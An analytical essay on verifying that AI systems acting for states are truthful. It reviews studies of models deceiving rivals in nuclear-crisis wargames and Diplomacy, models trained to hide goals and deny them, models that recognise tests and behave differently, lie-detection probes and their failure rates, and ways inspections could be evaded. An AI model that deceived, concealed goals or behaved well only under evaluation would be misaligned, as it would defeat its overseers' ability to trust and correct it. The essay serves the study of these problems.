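Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two imaginary states has better technology and more warheads. The other has a larger army and a leader whom the instructions describe as cunning and unpredictable. (This may encourage deceit, but each model played both states, and Payne found that its style stayed much the same.)

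Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next move, and chooses a signal and an action. The signal is what it publicly says it will do, and the action is what it actually does. There are 30 possible actions, each with a number that the models never see. Returning to the starting line is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a first limited nuclear strike is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The side that acts more aggressively generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

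Each side sees the other's signal only after the turn ends, together with the other's action. A false signal therefore can't mislead a rival about the current turn, but it can change what the rival expects later.

### How often the signals were true

Payne counts a signal as matching the action if the two are within about 50 points of each other. The models chose the signal and the action in the same step, so a mismatch is usually a false statement of intention rather than a change of mind.

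| Model and level of action | Matched | Action went further than signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all levels | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude, all levels | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini, all levels | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude, below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude, 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude, above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Claude's signals were mostly accurate when little was at stake, but its more dangerous actions usually went further than it had announced. On the last turn of one 40-turn game, it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) but then threatened its rival's cities (850). Payne says Gemini exceeded its signals at every level. He gives no similar breakdown for GPT-5.2, whose actions more often fell short of its signals than went beyond them.

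The scoring exaggerates the contrast between low and high stakes. The options low on the scale are so close together that a model could announce a diplomatic protest (3), send troops across the border (50), and still count as truthful. Above 175, an action just one step away from the signal usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to sort the turns by the action taken, which puts a mild signal followed by a nuclear threat in the high-stakes group. A rival can judge only by the signal, so it needs to know how often a mild signal was followed by a mild action, which the table does not show.

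Even so, Claude behaved rather like the person Evans and colleagues warn about, who builds trust with small truths before telling an important lie. Although its rivals could see its last five signals alongside its actions, and a longer record of its worst deceptions, they rated its signals highly credible 51% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's 52%. Gemini, which was unreliable at every level, got that rating only 21% of the time.

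GPT-5.2 created the opposite problem by making threats it did not carry out. Near the end of one game against Gemini, it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On the next turn, it signalled several nuclear strikes and chose to launch them, and the simulation's random accidents turned them into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, but its last signal was true. Gemini expected a bluff because of GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats, much as the German Secretary of State expected one from Russia in July 1914. A truthfulness agreement is meant to prevent such mistakes.

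### Whether being believed made war more likely

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it, which is much harder to reconcile with the proposal. If rivals fight sooner when they believe each other, an agreement that increases that belief could do harm. He bases this conclusion on the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model playing itself | Credibility of each side | Scenario | First nuclear step | Length of game |
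|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | A rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Allies watch for weakness | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | A race for minerals with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games do not support the conclusion. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but in all 40 turns they never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first. Each pair also played a different scenario, so the scenario could explain the differences as easily as credibility could. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence.

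His measure of credibility relies on the models' judgments of each other. Every turn, each model judged whether its rival's recent actions had matched its signals and whether the rival followed through on its threats. Claude scored well even though most of its nuclear-level actions went further than it had signaled. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model was truthful, and two copies of Claude could believe each other without either being truthful.

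A believed threat also differs from a truthful disclosure of strength. In Payne's game, each side received an estimate of both sides' forces every turn, so a truthful system could have added little about strength. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and although a state could withdraw, it had no option to propose dividing the territory. Better information therefore could not help the two sides find a settlement, though it does in Fearon's account. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions in the 21 games.

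The Claude pair's scenario also resembles the shifts in power that can cause war in Powell's model, even between fully informed states. The rising state's instructions said that its opportunity might not come again.

Still, a true statement of intent can give a rival a reason to act first. In the Claude game, the losing side noted its rival's high credibility, expected further conventional attacks it could not match, and turned to nuclear threats. Letting systems stay silent about military plans would remove only part of this danger.

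GPT-5.2's record also suggests that being believed can put a state at a disadvantage. In the games without a deadline, its rivals trusted it to show restraint, escalated against it, and won all four. In the strait model, a truthful weak responder also gets worse terms. But under Payne's rules the less aggressive side lost territory, so restraint would have hurt GPT-5.2 even if it had announced nothing. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it acted, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight games.

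The simulation also included accidents, which made an action more aggressive than its state intended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the state that caused one knew that it was unintended. The instructions invited the models to consider revealing this, but none did, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. A ban on false statements would not have required the models to disclose the accidents. An agreement would also need a duty to report accidents, similar to the 1936 radio convention's duty to correct errors, or at least a way for one system to question the other, which Payne's models did not have.

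### Speaking for a state without deciding for it

Payne's study attracted press attention mainly because at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, objects that governments will not let AI models decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It argues that political leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to than democratic ones. American law calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. None of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military concerned nuclear decisions.

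This is a good reason not to treat the 95% as a forecast, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. It is a much weaker objection to his results on signals, because a cabinet could keep every military decision for itself and still have an AI system answer a rival's questions.

False statements also arise differently when the AI system that speaks for a state does not make the state's decisions. Payne's models chose their own actions, so they had the information to announce them correctly. A state AI system would know only what its government told it. If the cabinet decided that the navy would open fire, the system might still announce an hour later that the navy would hold its fire. An agreement would therefore have to cover how quickly governments update their systems, as well as how the systems behave.

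One of the AI Frontiers arguments is that an AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist opponents who manipulate the information it receives, which has proved very hard. This argument applies more strongly to a system that speaks for a state in diplomacy, because the rival writes half of the conversation and could try to trick the system into revealing a secret or making a false promise.

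The commentary's own list of realistic dangers gives the proposal some support. The commentary predicts that AI will make war more likely, partly by causing leaders to misjudge their rivals. Military AI is harder to assess than ships or tanks, no state will reveal what its AI can do, and arms races reward exaggeration. Each of these adds to the private information that, in Fearon's account, helps cause some wars.

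### Talking without a duty to be truthful

Payne's models were not unusually warlike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models controlled eight nations during a 14-day crisis and escalated at first in every scenario. The paper also warns that language models invent facts and omit important ones, which could disrupt crisis diplomacy even if nobody meant to deceive.

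Letting models talk to each other may reduce the risk of war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of models chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. A model scored highest when it attacked a peaceful rival and lowest when it was attacked while doing nothing, but both scored higher if neither attacked than if both did. War broke out in 65% of 80 games without communication and in 42.5% of 80 games in which the models could send non-binding public messages.

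The messages themselves can hardly have caused this, because a model could read its rival's message only in the next round, and 33 of the 34 wars in the games with messages began in the first. The models were apparently more peaceful because they knew they would be able to talk, or because the mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative. The number of games in which both states attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number of one-sided attacks rose slightly, from 25 to 27, so the channel did not protect peaceful states from attack by their rivals.

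In some games, GPT-5 invented something close to a truthfulness commitment. It promised to announce any attack one round ahead and invited the other side to do the same. In another game, it answered a peace proposal by announcing an immediate attack, which was truthful but came too late to be a useful warning.

### Attempts to make models truthful

In 2022, Meta tried to build an honest negotiator, CICERO, to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta trained it on a selection of truthful dialogue and trained its messages to reflect the moves it expected to make. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined records of its games. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend those waters, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. It also broke agreements with other players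 when those agreements stopped serving its aims.

More recent general-purpose models also break promises in *Diplomacy*. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that, over eight games per model, the share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, as counted by other AI models. A broken promise was not necessarily a lie, because the player may have intended to keep it. Similarly, a state AI system's statement about what its government will do next week can be sincere and still turn out false.

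*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closest to comparing agents under a rule against lying with agents free of it. Agents in a game about managing shared resources announced their moves in advance. Those without permission to lie made false announcements 44% of the time. The rate was 65% among agents with permission, mostly because more of them named one target and attacked another. Since agents often made false announcements even without permission, the game cannot show how two truthful agents would behave towards each other.

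### What lying gained the models

The evidence on whether AI models gain from lying is mixed. In the negotiations in *PieArena* (2026), models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the deal, though they may have been better bargainers anyway. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for contracts deceived by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they fabricated more but did not win more often.

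In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied buyer and seller agents that each had a price at which they would walk away. Sometimes both agents knew both prices, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. On a scale from 0 (outright lying) to 4 (complete openness), agents that knew more than their counterparts averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They seldom lied outright, but they misled with technically true statements or withheld information, so a ban on false statements only would still allow most of this behaviour.

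The better-informed agents gained little from their advantage. When the seller knew both prices and the buyer did not, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached deals that gave the buyer about 70% of the gains, but in the strait model a proposer that knows its rival's minimum takes all the gains. If states used such AI models, a state that was truthful when its rival was not might lose less than the strait model predicts. This protection would probably not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small AI model to maximise its profit as a buyer, and it learned to use its information to get much better prices.

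Training for profit also made agents less honest, although nobody rewarded them for deceiving. When one model trained by playing both buyer and seller, the two sides lost up to 14% of the possible gains compared with untrained agents. A foreign ministry that trained its system only to win good terms could therefore make it deceptive without telling it to lie.

Comparing fully informed pairs with pairs that know only their own prices is the closest available substitute for comparing truthful states with unbound ones. The agents made a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every case, so the two kinds of pairs hardly differed in how often they agreed. The design made this likely, because a rice seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and a buyer's highest was between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always accept $2.10. Every negotiation was therefore like a safe dispute in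 the strait model, where uncertainty affects the terms but doesn't cause a war.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers how the operator of an online marketplace could instead design reputation penalties for agents, but no such operator has authority over rival states.

### The missing experiment

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare negotiations between two AI systems that must be truthful with negotiations between two that are free to lie. Such an experiment would not be difficult to build. Each model would represent a state with a secret level of strength or resolve, and the two would negotiate over something they could divide, with the option of a war that would harm both. Some of the disputes would have to be likely to lead to war.

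The experimenters would then run the same disputes with both systems truthful, with only one truthful, and with neither. They could not rely on instructions alone to keep a system truthful, because agents without permission to lie often lied anyway. A separate program with access to the secret facts could block false statements while still letting the systems decline to answer questions. It could also check claims about future actions against the action the model had chosen.

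To test whether any benefit came from accurate information or merely from trust, the simulations would need to vary what each side believed about the checks. In some games, both sides would know that the program was checking statements, and in others neither would. In a third group, one side would wrongly believe that its rival was under the same check, which would also show how much a secret liar could gain.

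The experiment would need far more games than Payne's. Researchers would need about 360 games under each arrangement to detect a fall in the rate of war from 40% to 30% by the usual statistical standards. They could also repeat the disputes with one state growing quickly in strength. If Powell is right, truthful systems should prevent many of the wars in the original disputes but few in the repeated ones.

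## Whether a rival could check that a state's system is truthful

A successful bluff is hard to detect from the outcome of a dispute, so a rival that wanted to catch false statements would have to examine the system that made them. The rival would need to establish that the system is truthful, that this system is the one sending the messages, and that the government has given it true information. A state could cheat on any one of these and still pass even a perfect inspection of the other two.

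### Telling a lie from a mistake

A test that only counts false answers cannot distinguish lies from errors. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions. A neutral question, asked three times, establishes what the model believes, meaning only the answer it gives consistently when not pushed towards another. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the belief is stable. A separate prompt then pressures the model to assert something false, for instance in a press statement. A second AI model works out what each answer asserts. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is mistaken if its belief contradicts the facts.

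Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%) and Grok 2 most often (63%). Evasive answers did not count as lies, which suits an agreement that lets systems stay silent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern across models may have held up better. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but, if anything, lied more, so a government could not assume that an upgrade would make a system more honest.

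*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, one of which resembles the position of a state AI system. In that kind, the model's instructions privately give it facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story.

MASK would be an imprecise test of a state's AI system. Its automatic scoring agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. It also relies on the model answering neutral questions sincerely, so a system that gave inspectors the same false answer under all conditions would appear mistaken rather than dishonest.

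### Detecting lies from internal activity

To detect a model that lies consistently, researchers examine its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes from text before producing each word. They use a probe, a small statistical program that learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers accompany false statements.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared two probes with two other detectors. One of these measures how the model leans between yes and no on unrelated follow-up questions, and the other is a separate AI model that reads the first one's written reasoning. When instructions told models to lie about trivia they knew, the probes and the yes-or-no detector had median accuracies of 81% to 85%. (This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 50%.)

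Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. Some assumed that the user was a woman but denied having any idea of the user's sex. The accuracy of the same three detectors fell to between 50% and 65%. The AI judge was 82% accurate, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning.

A government that instructed its system to lie would be more likely to be caught than one that trained it to lie. In a related study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated lies that the researchers had requested from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely recognised lies that the model told unprompted.

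Larger probes have since done much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, in which the false statements generally contradicted something earlier, then tested them on falsehoods that a reader could not recognise from the text alone. In the test closest to diplomacy, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. For all but the smallest model, the probes gave a false answer a higher score than a truthful one at least 98% of the time. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, this rate was above 90% for five, just over 80% for two, and 63% for the last.

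Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of those eight models to steer customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions described the customer as a business. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones. When the instructions described the customer as a free user, the model denied the same goal, and the probe caught 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free users. This is a particular worry for an inspector because a state AI system that would lie only in a crisis might similarly show nothing unusual in peacetime.

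*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that did not need access to the suspect model. The researchers replayed conversations by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's internal activity. When set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A rival could use this method without seeing any of the state's software, but a replay is unlikely to reveal a secret that exists only inside the original model.

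Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade their detectors, and they call doing so an important next step. Inspectors under an agreement between rivals would normally have to consider that a model had been trained this way, because they would suspect the government that built it. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the published code for an earlier probe. Correcting it cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. They conclude that current detectors may help as one tool among several but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that probes would work best if something consistent happened inside a model whenever it deceived, but researchers do not know whether anything does.

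### Training models to admit falsehoods

A developer can train a model to admit a lie when asked, instead of searching for signs of one. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 this way on only 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of the exchanges, and then replied honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true.

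The researchers tested the retrained model on much longer tasks, in which it had a second objective and orders to keep it secret. In one, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. When the researchers asked afterwards about hidden objectives, the original model always denied having one. The retrained model almost always confessed, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

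The secret objectives in this experiment came from the model's instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work on lies that a government had trained into a model. The retraining also did not stop the model from pursuing the secret objective. A state AI system trained this way could still lie and admit it only after the ships had moved.

A government that meant to cheat would also have little reason to train its system to confess. Inspectors might instead retrain a copy of the system themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest auditing persona in a separate add-on, which stays off while the main model does its normal work. Inspectors could turn on such an add-on for questioning without changing how the system behaves in use.

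A model's denial that it lied can still contain useful evidence about whether it did. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had answered truthfully and measured how close the models came to saying no. For the eight models with hidden goals, this simple measure did about as well as one of their most elaborate probes.

### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors want to know how a system will behave in a real crisis, but they can observe it only during an inspection. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its conduct and often understood their exact purpose. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. *A Calibrated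 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Certification means testing a system before use to establish that it is reliably truthful, and it is weaker if the system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose inspectors ask 3,000 questions and find no lies. If the test questions are a fair sample of real ones, the inspectors can be 95% confident that the system lies less than once in 1,000 answers. But if the system can tell test questions from real ones, the inspectors have learned only how it behaves in tests. A real crisis would be hard to imitate, because a system with access to the day's news and naval reports could check whether ships mentioned in a test question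 were actually at sea.

A model may also be honest only because it expects honesty to be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They trained copies on invented documents about what the automatic grader rewards, then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If a foreign ministry trained its system hard to win good terms, the system might be truthful with inspectors because it believed they were grading it, and behave differently with the rival.

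An AI system that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites one study in which models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But a government could train its system to behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have already trained a model to do this, and then made it behave during a test as it normally would by adjusting its internal activity. Inspectors could do the same only with access to the system's internals. They could also check a random sample of the messages the system had actually sent, so there would be no separate test for it to recognise.

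### Proving which system is speaking

A truthful system protects the rival only if it is the one answering the rival's questions. Attestation is technical proof of which system is answering. In the strait example, inspectors from state B would examine state A's system and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the files but does not reveal their contents. Both governments would keep a copy of the fingerprint. The chip running the system in A's foreign ministry would hold a secret key that nobody could extract. Each time the chip loaded a system, it would compute that system's fingerprint.

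B would add a random number to each question so that A could not reuse an old reply. The chip would then digitally sign the question, the random number, the answer and the fingerprint together. Only the secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the signature was valid and the fingerprint matched the one on record, B would know that the answer came from the inspected system, provided that the chip was sound. The signature would also prevent A from later disowning the statement and B from inventing one.

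Checking that a state's system is truthful is in one respect easier than policing other AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all the work the copies do. B could ignore any message without a valid signature, so it would not have to find A's other copies.

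However, the proof can be trusted only if the chip can. If A made the chip, A could have designed it to sign a false fingerprint. If B made it, A would be installing its rival's hardware in its own foreign ministry. There is no accepted way to show that a chip has no hidden functions. The theorem by DiGiovanni and Clifton avoids this difficulty by assuming that the programs can already read each other. No one has yet solved the problem of how a state could prove to an enemy that it has handed over a true copy of its system and not a well-behaved substitute.

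A possible workaround would let each side rely on its own chips. Messages would leave A's ministry through an optical fibre, and a splitter with no electronics would send an identical copy to each side's computer. B's computer would pass on only the fingerprint of each message. B would later pick some messages at random, and A would have to reproduce them in a sealed room by running the inspected system on the stored questions, files and instructions. A substitute system would be very unlikely to produce the same words. This is only a proposal, and it would require the system to always give exactly the same output for the same input, which current systems often fail to do.

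Updates also make checking harder, because any change to the model changes its fingerprint and B would have to inspect it again. The ministry could keep the model fixed and update only the files the model reads, perhaps hourly during a crisis, but then the fingerprint would not cover the information its answers depend on.

### Honest systems with false files

A government could lie to its rival through a system that passes every test, by giving the system false files. Suppose the northern squadron has six ships, but the government lists ten in the ministry's files. A system that reads the files and tells the rival there are ten would count as honest under MASK, and a perfect probe would find no lie. The signature would be valid, and a rerun in the sealed room would produce the same answer.

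Models do not accept everything they read. Højmark and colleagues put their invented facts into a model's training because they expected it to disbelieve implausible claims in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as it treats facts from its original training. On some measures the method worked nearly as well as training each fact in separately, but on others it fell short. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts through training documents and found that the documents' agreement with one another mattered much more than how credible they looked. A ship count is not an implausible claim, though, and a model with no other source of information about the squadron would have no grounds for doubting it.

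Only information from outside the ministry could expose the falsehood. A satellite could count the ships in harbour. The rival could also ask questions whose answers it already knew from its spies, without revealing which ones they were. If the ministry had falsified a tenth of its records at random, 30 such questions would all receive true answers only about 4% of the time. But a ministry would be more likely to falsify the records that its rival could not check, so the chance of exposure would be lower than this suggests.

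False claims are easier to expose when they can be checked against other evidence. Four extra ships, for example, would need crews, fuel and berths. An agreement could require the system to compare the fleet list with payrolls, fuel accounts and satellite images available to both sides, and to report any conflict between them. Forging all of these consistently would take more people than forging the fleet list alone, and any of them might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, and notes that they have strong precedents. Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat is one such precedent.

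Independent data would help much less with claims about resolve, for which the ministers may be the only source.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose the rival has the right system with true files, and runs a lie detector on everything the system tells it. The detector catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements, as the best probe did in the Bird Labs experiment. Over a year the system makes 10,000 statements, of which 10 are lies. The detector flags about 9 of the lies and about 200 of the 9,990 honest statements, so about 96% of the statements it flags are honest.

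The table repeats the calculation with the other published rates. *AgentDecept* reports its hit rate over whole runs and its false-alarm rate over single turns, so its figures fit the example only roughly.

| Detector | Lies caught | False-alarm rate | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs probe | 94% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 96% |
| Earlier probe, after correction | 73.2% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 93% |
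| *AgentDecept* probe, looser setting | 56.8% | 2% | 6 | 200 | 97% |
| *AgentDecept* probe, stricter setting | 18.9% | 1% | 2 | 100 | 98% |

An agreement that collapsed after one accusation would not last. With the probe's 2% false-alarm rate, a state that never lied would have only an even chance of making 34 statements without a false alarm. If its system made 200 statements in a crisis, that chance would be less than 2%. In the worked model, the agreement stops deterring lies if the rival wrongly accuses a truthful state in more than about 6% of disputes, even if the rival catches every lie. With 200 statements per dispute, that limit allows roughly one false alarm per 3,100 honest statements, about one-sixtieth of the probe's rate.

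A rival could catch a system that lies often by counting alarms instead of acting on each one. A system that lied in a tenth of its statements would set off about 1,120 alarms a year, compared with about 200 for a truthful system. But a system that lied only 10 times in a year would set off about 209, and a truthful one could easily reach that number by chance.

The rival could treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Suppose a second check, independent of the first, catches 90% of lies and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. The rival would then make about eight correct accusations and two wrong ones a year. This is far better, but still two too many if a single wrong accusation would end the agreement. A second probe would probably not be independent, because an honest statement that sets off one probe may well set off another. A satellite image or a port record would be a better check.

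The accused state would also dispute the evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts on either side could check the measurement. No probe reading is accepted as evidence in this way, because AI researchers themselves disagree about what such readings prove.

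### What inspectors would learn

Inspection would give a rival access to one of the government's most sensitive systems. Its files might show where the submarines were, and its instructions might include the worst terms the cabinet would accept. Methods that expose lies can expose these secrets too. The model that Li and colleagues retrained revealed information it had been strictly instructed to protect. That was welcome when the secret was a harmful plan, but a state allowed to keep silent about its submarines would lose that protection if inspectors could question a copy trained to confess. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and secrecy in arms control, and here it applies to a single system that holds many secrets.

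Inspectors could examine the model before it received any secrets. They could give it invented files, much as MASK supplies private facts, and see whether it lied about them or declined to answer. They would then record the model's fingerprint, and the ministry would add the real files. The inspectors would learn how the system handles confidential information without seeing any. The Bird Labs result limits what such a test can prove, because a model may behave differently once its instructions change.

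Checks on real messages would have to use the real files. In a sealed room, B's computer could examine everything needed to reproduce an answer but send out only "match" or "no match", which A's officials would see before it left. Daley calls the general requirement "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

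Some alternatives reveal less, but they also provide weaker evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a state declare how it uses its large-scale computing power and that its rival check the declarations. This is partly because computing can be accounted for less intrusively than other resources. Such checks could help enforce a limit on training new models, but they would not show whether an AI system's statements were true.

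Even one-word verdicts can leak information over time. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal a laboratory's schedule when analysts combine them with records of power consumption and satellite images. A rival can also store the data until it has better tools, he warns. In the strait, a sudden rise in how often A's ministry updated its files might show that the navy was preparing to move. Daley also expects a vicious circle, in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, and its rival, still in doubt, demands more.

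*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI evaluator trusted by both sides could examine a system and report only whether it complied. It adds that this would require favourable developments in AI technology. Both states would also need to be convinced that the evaluator itself was truthful.

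## What published truthfulness standards would require of state systems

Inspectors would also need a rule for deciding which statements break the agreement. No government appears to have written one for diplomacy, but researchers, AI companies and governments have published rules on truthful AI for other purposes. Three examples from the strait dispute show how well those rules would apply to state systems. State A has 40 missiles within range of the strait, but its AI system tells state B that A has 60. The system also warns that A's navy will fire if B's ships pass the northern lighthouse, although A's cabinet has decided that it won't. When B asks where A's submarines are, the system declines to answer.

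### The missile count

Under the negligent-falsehood standard, Evans and colleagues would judge the missile count both on everything known at the time of judgment, including facts that came out after the count was given, and on what an AI system could have recognised when it gave the count. B would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it.

One proposed method gives each statement two accuracy scores between 0 and 1, one from evaluators and one from a group of benchmark AI systems. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and A's system claims that A has 60 missiles. The evaluators, who have found out that A has 40, give the claim a score of 0.05. If the ministry's files list 40, benchmark systems that read them will also give a very low score, and the claim is a negligent falsehood. If the ministry has altered the files to list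 60, the benchmark systems may give the claim 0.9, in which case A's system is not negligent and the ministry is responsible.

Their other method compares a statement with what similar AI systems would say in the same position. If a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, and other sales systems would have described the hats more accurately, the claim is negligent. This would work badly between states. Few comparable systems would exist, and most would belong to ministries with the same reasons to exaggerate. The evaluators could build a comparison system themselves, as Evans and colleagues suggest, but for a fair comparison it would need to read A's files, so settling an argument about one number could mean showing an outside body the whole missile inventory.

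Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Evaluators would at first know much less about a rival's missiles than the rival's system does. If they could not check a claim, they would have to either penalise it, which would punish some true statements, or accept it, which would let the system lie freely.

On questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as how a minimum wage affects employment, the standard allows almost any statement with suitable caveats. That is sensible for economics, but A knows how many missiles it has. "We may have as many as 60" would be harder to condemn than a flat claim of 60, even though the doubt is invented. An agreement would have to count a government's pretended uncertainty about its own forces as a false statement too.

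Small errors should count for much less than large ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators rating a whole system could subtract each accuracy score from 1 and raise the result to a power. With a power of 3, a claim of 41 missiles that scored 0.9 would count as 0.001, while the claim of 60 would count as about 0.86. This would help keep a small miscount from ending the agreement.

### The empty threat

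Evans and colleagues deal with statements about the future mostly in footnotes. If an AI system breaks a promise about its own behaviour, they would probably call the promise negligent, unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep. In discussing trust in business, they would similarly treat a commitment as false if it wasn't carried out, unless something substantial and unpredictable happened.

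Under this rule, the threat to fire becomes false if B's ships pass the lighthouse and A's navy does nothing. If the ships turn back, nobody learns whether the threat was true, so the rule would identify only bluffs that had already failed.

It could also punish a government whose threat was sincere. Suppose A's cabinet had meant to fire but changed its mind as the ships approached. A would be in breach for holding fire, though it would have complied by firing. This might make A's threats more credible, as they are when a leader stakes his standing at home on them, but it would also give governments a reason to start a war, which the agreement was meant to prevent. The exception for unexpected events might excuse A if B had made a surprising new offer, but it would not obviously excuse a cabinet that had simply changed its mind.

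A safer standard would judge a threat by what the government had decided when its system spoke. A's cabinet had already decided not to fire, so the threat was false when A's system made it, whatever the ships did next. If the cabinet had decided to fire and later relented, the threat would have been true. The drawback is that the evidence would be in A's cabinet records. If the cabinet has decided nothing, the only true statement is that it has not decided.

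The rule in the footnotes works much better for reassurances. If A's system promises that A's navy will not fire first and it does, B will find out. Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthful AI system could later confirm whether the parties had kept their promises, which would help where compliance is harder to observe, as with a promise to stand down a reserve unit.

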